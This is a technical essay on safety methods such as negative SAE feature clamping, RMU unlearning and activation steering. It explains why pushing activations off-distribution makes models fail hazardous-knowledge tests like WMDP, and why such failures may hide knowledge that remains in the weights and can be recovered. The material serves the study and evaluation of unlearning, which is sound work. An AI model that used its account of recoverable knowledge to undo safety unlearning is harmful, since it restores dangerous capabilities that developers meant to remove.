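# Safety methods that push a model's activations off-distribution: why they work and what they hide

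## What is an off-distribution activation, and what would it mean to remove knowledge?

Some methods for making language models safer change a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input text and output text. These methods are usually meant to stop the model from helping with something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon. A few of them push the activations so far from their ordinary values that the rest of the network can't make use of them. Negative clamping does this by setting an internal feature to a fixed negative value whenever that feature fires. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced another such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to map its activations on hazardous text to one fixed random vector. A model changed in either way can fail questions it used to answer, but the failure alone doesn't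 show whether the knowledge is gone or is intact but unused.

### Activations and how to change them

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A few dozen layers update this vector in order, each computing something from it and adding the result back in. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

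Training sets a model's weights, which determine what every layer computes. Activations are what those weights produce from a particular text. The model's knowledge of the world is stored in the weights, but as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, training spreads each fact over many parameters that also carry other facts. There is therefore no single entry on a virus, for example, that someone could delete.

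Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, and many concepts and behaviours seem to have one. To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers commonly average the activations on text that shows it and subtract the average on text that does not. They can then use the direction v to edit an activation h. Activation addition replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Directional ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which deletes the component along v and leaves the rest.

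A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows finer edits. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own direction and a strength of zero or more. An encoder E computes the strengths, and a decoder D adds up the features at those strengths to give the rewritten activation, D(E(h)). To edit a feature, one changes its strength before decoding. Zero ablation sets the strength to zero, and negative clamping sets it below zero, a value the encoder never produces.

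All of these edits can be made at run time by extra code that changes the activation as it passes through the network and leaves the weights unchanged. Turning the code off restores the original model. Fine-tuning methods such as RMU instead continue training and alter the weights, so the model produces different activations without extra code. An intervention that leaves the weights alone cannot have removed information from them, which is why *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) likens run-time interventions to external filters. Changing the weights might remove information, or it might leave the information in place and disrupt the model's access to it.

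### How far from normal?

An activation is off-distribution when it is unlike those the unmodified model produces on real text. It can differ in size, direction, or combination of values, and an unusual combination is the easiest to miss.

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates. On real text, each averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so each nearly always falls between 8 and 12. Their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high, the other tends to be high too. On a plot, natural activations form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The points A = (11.5, 11.5) and B = (11.5, 8.5) both have coordinates within the normal range, but only A lies inside the ellipse. B lies far outside it because real text almost never produces a high first coordinate with a low second one.

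| Measure | A | B | 95% of natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 11.5 | 11.5 | 8.0 to 12.0 |
| Second coordinate | 11.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 to 12.0 |
| Vector norm (length) | 16.3 | 14.3 | 11.4 to 16.8 |
| Straight-line distance from the average | 2.1 | 2.1 | below 2.7 |
| Cosine similarity to the average | 1.000 | 0.989 | above 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.54 | 6.71 | below 2.45 |

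B looks more ordinary than A by norm, and the two are indistinguishable by straight-line distance. Cosine similarity compares only direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. B's cosine similarity of 0.989 is close to 1 but low compared with the natural range.

Mahalanobis distance gives the clearest warning, because it scales each deviation by how much natural activations vary in that direction. For an activation x, an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, it is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). B's deviation of (1.5, −1.5) runs across the cigar-shaped cloud of natural activations, where the variance is only 0.1, so the squared distance is 4.5/0.1 = 45. A's deviation is just as long but runs lengthwise, where the variance is 1.9, so its squared distance is about 2.4. Another option, which doesn't use an average, is to find the nearest natural activation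 in a large sample. Nearly one in five natural activations lies within one unit of A, compared with fewer than one in five thousand for B.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from one activation with the other coordinate from a second can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The only convex shape that such mixing never leaves is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the drift in real models and found that even passing activations through an SAE with no feature edited produces vectors measurably apart from the natural ones.

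Layers of real models do respond to combinations of coordinate values. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, collected natural activations and shuffled each coordinate independently across the sample. This preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the combinations. Natural activations generally grow in norm as they pass through the layers, whereas synthetic ones shrank at many layers. The team also sampled synthetic activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and full covariance as the natural ones. These were harder to distinguish, but norm growth still separated them from natural activations at the best layers, with AUROC scores between 0.965 and 0.997 in three model families (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Mahalanobis distance depends only on mean and covariance, so the Gaussian samples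 have the same average squared distance as natural activations. A large Mahalanobis distance is therefore good evidence that an activation is off-distribution, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is natural.

Which measure works best depends on the model. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of the norm is only 2% to 8% of its mean, so an activation of three times the usual length stands out. For Gemma 3, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports activations whose norms vary widely around 62,000 but which point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99). Straight-line distance in Gemma 3 mostly tracked the norm, and in one fine-tuned version it gave a correlation of the opposite sign to the one from cosine similarity.

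It is sensible to report any measure against its natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for its interventions, comparing their cosine similarity and norm ratio with the 5th to 95th percentiles among unedited activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance and counts an activation as off-distribution when it lies beyond the 95th percentile. It first compresses the activations to a few dimensions, because estimating a distribution over thousands of dimensions would take far more samples than are available.

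None of these distances predicts what an odd activation will do. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, which are computations that an intervention can trigger but natural inputs never do. Liu then tested whether distance could identify the interventions that got the right answer through a planted pathway. Two standard measures, including distance to the nearest natural activation, reached an AUROC of at most 0.62 on every task.

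### Suppressed, disabled or removed

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. When a changed model fails a question about viruses, people say it has unlearned the answer, which can mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the output is suppressed, meaning that the model still works out the answer but does not give it, as when it refuses. Failure on ordinary questions is enough to support this claim. Researchers can also show that the answer is still present inside the model, for example by training a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) to pick the right option from a middle layer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why hidden activations can hold information that hardly shows in the output. The last stage of a model can be made insensitive to a piece of information, while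 the amount held in the hidden activations depends only on the earlier stages.

A stronger claim is that the computation is disabled, meaning that the information stays in the weights but the model's computation does not use it. To support this claim, researchers need to show that the answer is missing from the intermediate activations as well as the output, and that it comes back when they undo the disturbance without supplying the facts. A failed probe is not enough by itself, because a probe would also fail on a model that had never held the information.

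Knowledge has been removed if the information is no longer in the weights, so that only teaching it again could restore it. Deeb and Roger (2024) define this precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, consider a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been the other year, and the model had been trained on texts from that world. If unlearning removes the answer, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

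Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split a set of independent facts into five parts, make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four parts, and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, retraining on four parts cannot teach the model the fifth. If the model recovers the facts in the fifth part, unlearning had not removed them. If its accuracy stays at chance, removal is more likely, but how much more depends on how far one trusts that no better recovery method exists. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) likewise hold that one successful recovery, with the weights unchanged or trained only on nearly unrelated data, is enough to show that unlearning failed.

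Other papers use slightly different categories. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods into two classes by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. Shankar and colleagues use three levels, but in their middle level the knowledge inside the model is weakened. Disabling need not weaken anything in the weights, which makes it easier to mistake for removal and possibly easier to reverse.

### The model that never saw the data

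The ideal comparison for a model that has had knowledge removed is a model trained from scratch without the material in question. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to make the two approximately indistinguishable. Most of the literature uses the word more loosely.

The comparison with a model retrained without the material matters because a score means little alone. A model that never saw any virology can still guess and reason from related facts, so its score won't be zero and may differ from chance. It can also learn virology if taught, so quick relearning suggests that knowledge remained only if the retrained model takes much longer. A model ignorant of virology often gives fluent wrong answers. One that refuses everything or produces gibberish has therefore become less like the retrained model, even as its score falls.

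Retraining a large model for each request costs too much, but researchers have built the comparison at moderate size. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' performance on biothreat questions, as would be expected if the knowledge was missing rather than hidden. The comparison is still approximate, because hazardous documents don't come labelled and the team had to define hazardous knowledge with keywords and a classifier. Its stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

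### What the tests measure

Unlearning methods need a forget set, which holds texts whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, which holds texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Li and colleagues drew their biology forget set from research papers and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. The knowledge to remove can be closely related to the knowledge to keep. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, try to keep medicine out of a model and biology in.

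Most researchers check the result with two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option questions written by experts, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and cover its precursors, its components and closely related topics. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from law to college biology, and serves as a proxy for general knowledge. Researchers hope the WMDP score will fall to about 25%, which is chance, while the MMLU score stays the same. Recent open models start far above chance on WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 86.4% on the biology questions for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

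O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a test-taker who knows no biology can score well above the 25% expected by chance. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left a subset of 868. On the full set, a fall to 25% may mean that an edit has damaged the model's ability to handle the questions, including its use of shortcuts, rather than removed its knowledge of biology.

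WMDP also doesn't measure danger directly. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, includes a similar caveat.

The usual evidence that an unlearning method works is a low WMDP score and a steady MMLU score. These scores measure only the model's outputs, so they are equally consistent with the knowledge being suppressed, disabled or removed. We still need to determine which of these claims is justified for negative clamping, RMU, and edits to the direction linked to a model's refusals.

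## Why does a network fail when its activations leave their normal range?

Training fits each layer to the activations that earlier layers produce on real text. It doesn't determine what a layer does with other activations, so an off-distribution activation could have almost any effect. In practice, small pushes usually do little, and very large ones can make the output nearly independent of the text. The effect of large pushes is easier to explain because most of it follows from a rescaling step called normalisation.

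### What normalisation does to a large push

Each layer of a typical language model has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how the Llama models connect these blocks to the residual stream, an arrangement that most major open models share. Each block makes a copy of the activation h, rescales it to a standard length, computes an output F from the copy, and adds that output to the original:

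h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

Here d is the number of coordinates in h, and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. If d is 4,096, the rescaled copy has norm 64 regardless of ‖h‖.

Suppose an activation has norm 20, and an intervention adds a vector of norm 200 at a right angle to it. The sum has norm √(20² + 200²) ≈ 201. Rescaling to norm 64 would normally multiply the original signal by 64/20 = 3.2, but after the push it multiplies the signal by only 64/201 ≈ 0.32. The original signal therefore enters the next block with norm about 6.4 instead of 64, and the added vector makes up nearly all of the block's input.

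| Norm of added vector | Norm of the sum | Signal strength after rescaling | Cosine similarity of two unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 97% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 60 | 63.2 | 32% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 201 | 10% | 0.99 |

The last column shows the effect of adding the same vector to two perpendicular activations of norm 20. A vector of norm 200 leaves them pointing in almost the same direction, so the next block receives nearly the same input for both. A vector of norm 5 barely changes the angle between them. Strong negative clamping and RMU can both leave activations dominated by one direction in this way.

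Something similar happens naturally on some tokens, mostly the first in a text. Sun and colleagues found that a few coordinates of these tokens grow to several orders of magnitude above the usual scale. Rescaling then shrinks all the other coordinates, and in Llama 2 7B different tokens with these spikes come out with cosine similarities close to 1. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first. The models still work normally because the spikes were present during training, and attention uses the near-constant vectors as a fixed reference point. A huge norm is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the answer depends on a token's content and that content reaches the later layers far weaker than in training.

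Later layers can't easily shrink the added vector. RMSNorm(2h) equals RMSNorm(h), so a block's output depends on the activation's direction, not its length, and the block can't add a larger correction just because the activation is longer. Finlayson and colleagues found that for very large activations, a block's effect approaches f(x) = x + c, where c is a constant. As the push grows, the rescaled input approaches a single direction, so the block adds nearly the same vector whatever the text was.

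*Chaos in reason* (2026) writes out the derivative of RMSNorm. For a small change to x, RMSNorm removes the part that lies along x and multiplies the rest by √d/‖x‖ before it reaches the next block. If ‖x‖ is ten times larger than usual, an ordinary update from one layer reaches the next at a tenth of its usual strength.

Normalisation can also weaken an added vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained to improve reasoning worked less well at layer 24 than at layer 25. Inserting the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation, instead of before it, removed most of the difference.

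### From attention to the output

The attention block multiplies each token's rescaled activation by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score for token i attending to token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the block uses them to average the values.

Suppose the push of norm 200 reaches every token. Each rescaled activation is then roughly u + s/10, where u comes from the added vector and s is what the token would normally have supplied. If we leave out the adjustment for word position, multiplying a query by a key gives four terms:

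- The term from u and u is the same for every pair of tokens.
- The term from the querying token's s and the key's u is the same for every j. The softmax ignores it, because adding one number to all the scores doesn't change the weights.
- The term from the query's u and the key's s can favour some tokens over others, but it favours the same ones whichever token is attending.
- The term from both tokens' s is the only one that compares their content, and it is a hundred times smaller than usual.

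A score gap of 5 normally gives one token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of another. Dividing the gap by 100 reduces it to 0.05 and the ratio to about 1.05. Attention can no longer pick out the word in a question that matters for the answer, and the values it averages carry their content at a tenth of the usual strength. If the push affects only some tokens, the others can still exchange information normally but receive mostly u from the affected ones.

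In a Llama-style MLP block, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the rescaled activation. It applies a function called SiLU to the first and multiplies the result by the second. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. For example, a unit's gate input might be +3 for questions about viruses and −3 for other questions. SiLU turns these into 2.86 and −0.14, so the unit is active only for questions about viruses. After the push, the inputs shrink to +0.3 and −0.3, and u adds the same offset to both. If the offset is −4, SiLU gives −0.09 and −0.06, and the gate is shut for both. If it is +4, SiLU gives 4.24 and 3.61, and the gate is open for both. The weights used to recall a fact about viruses may be unchanged, but the unit no longer responds to the subject of the question.

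After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix to get a score for every possible next token. If u still dominates, these scores are nearly the same for every question. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always picks the same letter gets about 25% right.

### Why small pushes do little

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the early-layer activation for the last token of a short text in random directions, keeping its norm constant. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, whereas the arithmetic of normalisation suggests an effect that grows smoothly with the push. They called this flat region around a real activation a plateau. There was no such delay when they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance.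 Heimersheim warned that there might be a trivial explanation, and later lost confidence in a second result from the same post, about which directions the model is most sensitive to.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model's final activation changes as an early activation is moved in a straight line from one prompt's value, A, to another's, B. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The researchers replaced the activation after the first layer with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation had moved. For dissimilar prompts, it stayed close to its starting value, jumped near the middle, and then levelled off. They called the flat parts stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated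 prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while in untrained models the distance grew almost linearly with α. They saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

The plateau around an activation depends on more than whether its features are plausible. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing the active SAE features in a real activation with others that fire about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. These artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, even when the team also matched the angles between features. An SAE edit can therefore produce an activation that the model processes differently from a natural one, even if every feature strength is positive and ordinary.

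Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up gradually, as each layer flattens them a little more. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Normalisation doesn't seem to create the plateaus, since a version of the model without it gave nearly the same curves. However, that version had been fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so its MLP blocks may have learned to do some of what normalisation used to do.

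Layers also partly cancel one another's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the second update tended to oppose the first, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. To test whether the first update caused this opposition, they scaled it up or down before the next layer received it. The opposition grew roughly in proportion until the first update reached about twice its normal size, then began to weaken.

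This correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how strongly the next layer responds to small changes along each direction. Many of the main directions in a layer's update had values near −1, which means the next layer cancels them almost completely. Others had values around 0.5, which means it amplifies them. The researchers suggest that steering needs large pushes because it has to exceed this correction, but they did not test that explanation. The correction might fail for large changes partly because of normalisation, which makes the next block less sensitive to any given change when the activation is longer.

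### Error correction and basins

Models may learn to ignore small changes in their activations because their features interfere with one another. Researchers think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others. In theory, a model that computes with such features has to suppress this interference but preserve the features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over several.

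Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. In the main experiment, they rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the norm constant, and recorded the angle at which the activations near the end of the model changed by more than a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair, and fitted the results to the equation

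(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. When p is 2, mixtures get no special treatment. When p is higher, a mixture needs a larger push than a single direction does.

The median p was 2.30 for directions found by contrasting texts, such as "he" with "she", 2.19 for SAE features, and 2.16 for directions chosen to have the largest effect on later layers. For three kinds of control direction, it was between 1.97 and 2.02. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. In a toy network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4.

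The pattern is consistent, but the effect in language models is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge other explanations. For example, the model might move any slightly unusual activation back towards the natural ones, without treating individual features specially. In preliminary work, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not behave like features.

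Finlayson and colleagues describe the same resistance geometrically. They rotated activations through full circles at constant norm, passed them through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed during the rotation. Natural activations lie in attracting basins, regions where the layers draw nearby activations closer together. A barrier where the output changes quickly usually separates two natural activations, while two artificial activations usually share a single basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. Artificial activations also became more like natural ones over later layers, at least in how their norms grew.

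If basins matter for behaviour, steering should work best when it moves an activation into one. The team tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. When they chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation reached the neighbouring basin, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time on a held-out sample of web text, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it supports the view that a push can move an activation into another natural basin and produce coherent output of a different kind.

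The basin experiments had a different outcome from the push of norm 200, which caused a failure. They kept the norm constant, so they tested unusual directions at an ordinary length. Finlayson and colleagues had also tried moving along straight lines, but found this difficult because of the x + c behaviour at large norms. Error correction explains why a model tolerates modest edits, but it gives no reason to expect recovery from a push ten times as long as the activation.

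### The validity-decay model of steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose one formula for both useful steering and the breakdown that follows when it is too strong. They assume that on text the model handles well, the activations at a layer lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. They also assume that later layers become less able to use an activation as it moves away from this surface. They call this ability validity, and give it a value between 0 and 1. When someone adds m times a fixed vector to the activations, the average validity is

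D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵏ

where m₀ is the strength at which the edited activation meets the surface, L sets how far it can move before validity drops much, and k sets how steeply validity falls. All three can differ between positive and negative m.

In this model, the preference for the concept being steered follows (αm + β)D(m) + b, where α, β and b are constants. The factor αm is the intended effect, and the validity D(m) reduces it. If m₀ is 0, L is 4 and k is 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2, and 0.04 at m = 10. With α = 1, the steering term αmD(m) rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and then falls to 0.38. Steering at m = 10, five times the best strength, therefore gives less than half the maximum effect. General usefulness has no term that increases with m, so it only declines as validity falls.

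For each prompt, Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities of two opposite answers, one showing a trait and one not. They define preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and utility as the log-odds of the pair's combined probability. They varied m in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B and fitted their curves to the results. Most fits had an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The curves had similar shapes when the researchers changed weights instead of adding a vector, so the formula may also be relevant to fine-tuning methods.

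They did not directly measure the manifold, the distance from it or validity. They inferred D(m) from the same curves it is supposed to explain, and the preference formula has up to nine adjustable parameters. A good fit therefore shows that performance declines smoothly, but is only weak evidence that distance from a manifold is the cause. Normalisation would also reduce performance as the push grows. The utility measure can also miss good answers, because a model can give both prepared answers a low probability and still write a good third one.

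The fits also transfer unevenly to new prompts. On test prompts, the utility curves fitted to the training prompts had an R² of at least 0.96 for steering vectors in all but one case. Some preference curves did far worse, particularly those for directly trained weights, where the lowest R² was −12.03. An R² below zero means the curve predicts the data worse than the average does.

### Adding to an activation and overwriting it

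An added vector can make the output almost independent of the text without destroying any information in the activation. For example, adding (100, 0) to the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives (103, 1) and (101, 3). Anyone who knows the added vector can subtract it to recover the originals. If we instead replaced both activations with (100, 0), we couldn't tell which was which, because the results would be identical.

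If an edit changes an activation h to h′ = h + c, where c is a known constant, subtracting c recovers h, apart from rounding errors. Replacing every h with the same vector r removes all information about the text. Many edits fall between these cases. For example, setting the component along one direction to a fixed value, which is zero in directional ablation, overwrites only that component.

Cosine similarity is a poor way to distinguish adding from overwriting. The vectors (103, 1) and (101, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although the difference between them is the same as before. A better check is to subtract the average edited activation and measure how much the remainder still varies with the text.

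The spikes that Sun and colleagues studied are a natural example of adding and then subtracting. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds huge values to the residual stream. Most later blocks add much less to the same coordinates. Block 62 then cancels the huge values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the activation to its normal range.

Overwriting activations destroys information only at the layer and tokens where it happens. Earlier layers have already computed their activations, and other tokens may still carry some of the information. If the overwriting covers every token, later layers receive no information about the question, but their weights can be unchanged.

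Neither case by itself shows what has happened to the weights. Suppose the MLP block in layer 20 stores a fact about a virus, and layer 7 now produces the same vector for every question about viruses. The model can't answer questions about the virus, but the fact may still be in layer 20.

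## What happens when a feature is clamped to a negative value?

Negative clamping can make a model fail questions it used to answer, although the knowledge stays in the weights. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that setting a biology feature to zero did not change the model's answer, but setting it to a large negative value did. The feature's direction may have a specific effect on what the model recalls about biology, which the clamp reverses. Or the feature may only detect biology text, in which case almost any large push to the activations at the same tokens would also change the answer.

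### The clamping rule

The team used two chat models from Google with roughly 2 billion parameters each, gemma-2b-it and its successor gemma-2-2b-it. For gemma-2b-it, they trained their own SAE at layer 9 of 18, using 120 million tokens of web text. This SAE has about 16,000 features, and around 20 of them fire on a typical token. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a layer 3 SAE of similar size from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

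To choose features in gemma-2-2b-it, they measured how often each one fires on the WMDP biology forget set and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features that fire on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fire on the forget set, and kept the top 10, 20 or 50. They then clamped these features to a fixed negative value, −c.

An SAE describes an activation as h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε. Each f is a feature's strength, each d is its direction, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to capture. Clamping a feature that has strength f and direction d gives

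h′ = h − (f + c)d

Zero ablation is the case where c is 0. If c is 20, the clamp moves a token by 20.1 when the feature barely fires (f = 0.1) and by 30 when it fires strongly (f = 10). It doesn't move tokens on which the feature doesn't fire. The feature therefore acts mainly as a switch for adding a nearly constant vector.

The encoder's last step turns negative values into zero, so the decoder never receives a negative strength in training. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) explains that the Gemma Scope encoders also apply a learned threshold to each feature, so that only a few fire on each token.

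A negative strength doesn't by itself make the edited activation unnatural, even though the SAE's encoder can't produce one. The encoder gives a strength of zero to every activation that lacks the feature, including those that point the opposite way, so real text can produce negative components along a feature's direction. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a minimal example with a unit direction u, where the activation au has strength a and −bu has strength zero, even if b is larger than a. If a clamped activation is off-distribution, the more likely reasons are the size of the push and the mismatch with the other features, which still indicate biology text while this one is far below any value seen with them.

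### Feature 9163

Farrell and colleagues wanted to test only questions whose answers the model knew. Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly, but only 172 of them in all 24 possible orders of the four options. Even this subset doesn't test knowledge alone, because for 39 of the 172 questions the model chose the right option in every order without being shown the question.

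Their main example is feature 9163 in gemma-2b-it, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest strength was 10.88 on WMDP text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. The team chose a question about antibiotic resistance in animals, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99, and varied the clamp value. The middle column below shows how far each clamp would move a token with a feature strength of 5.

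| Clamped strength | Distance moved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The correct answer keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | 10 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | 15 to 20 | Probability starts to shift from the correct answer to one wrong answer |
| −18 to −20 | 23 to 25 | The wrong answer reaches a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20, down to −200 | Over 25 | The answer stays the same, and predictions of web text get worse |

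The wrong answer is on the same subject and sounds plausible, but it treats resistance as a property of the animals instead of their bacteria and leaves out natural selection, which the correct answer relies on. The feature fired mainly on the words of the correct option, so the clamp changed the activations most on those words. The model may have rejected that option because it could no longer process those words properly, rather than because the clamp removed the idea of selection.

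With the options arranged in each of the 24 possible orders, the clamped model answered wrongly in 19 and correctly in 5. A model that had adopted a different belief would be wrong in all 24, while one that guessed, or always picked the same letter, would be right in about 6. The result for this question is therefore closer to losing the answer than to replacing it with a different one. For other questions and features, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24, and Farrell and colleagues left open which kind of failure was typical.

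The side effects were small. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30, and at −20 the loss on web text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) increased very slightly. Feature 9163 fires weakly on ordinary web text and mostly on related topics, so most other text never triggers the push. The small side effects show that the trigger is selective, but the push could still be very disruptive where it occurs.

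Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features that fire on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only biology-related features changed the answer with few side effects. But switching to another feature changes both the tokens that receive the push and its direction, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters.

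### Why might zero ablation fail?

The simplest explanation is that zero ablation moves the activation too little. The plateau experiments showed that the original network tolerates small changes, and the sweep of feature 9163 has a similar shape, with a long flat stretch followed by a rapid change. Farrell and colleagues measured this directly, but in detail only for one feature and one question, and their general conclusion that zero ablation is ineffective rests on this case.

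They did not test several other explanations:

- **Redundancy.** Other features, or the activations of other tokens, may carry the same information. To test this, one could set many related features to zero together and see whether the model starts to fail.
- **Split features.** An SAE may divide one concept among several narrow features, so that deleting one leaves the others. Comparing SAEs of different sizes would help here, and Farrell and colleagues proposed such a comparison as future work.
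- **SAE error.** The answer may depend on ε, which stays in place when someone deletes a feature from the original activation.

There is indirect evidence that the error matters. When the team replaced gemma-2-2b-it's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out ε, the loss on web text rose by 0.886. This means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by more than half. The missing part clearly contains a lot that the model uses. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calls this part the "dark matter" of SAEs. Nobody has shown that it contains the answers to these biology questions.

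Normalisation can explain why a push along a single direction works even when the information is redundant, split or missing from the SAE. A long enough push also weakens the other features and ε, so it can block information that the SAE never identified. A successful negative clamp is therefore poor evidence that the clamped feature held the knowledge.

### Does the direction matter?

Farrell and colleagues recognised that their method might work by pushing activations off-distribution, with the encoder acting as a classifier for biology text. To test this, they kept the original features as triggers but changed the direction of the push by clamping a randomly chosen feature whenever one of the originals fired.

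In gemma-2-2b-it, replacing the directions of the top 10 features at layer 3 with random ones greatly weakened unlearning and did more damage to predictions of web text. A large push at the chosen tokens was evidently not enough, and the team concluded that the specific directions contributed significantly. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the original ones, so the choice of tokens seems to have mattered much more than the direction.

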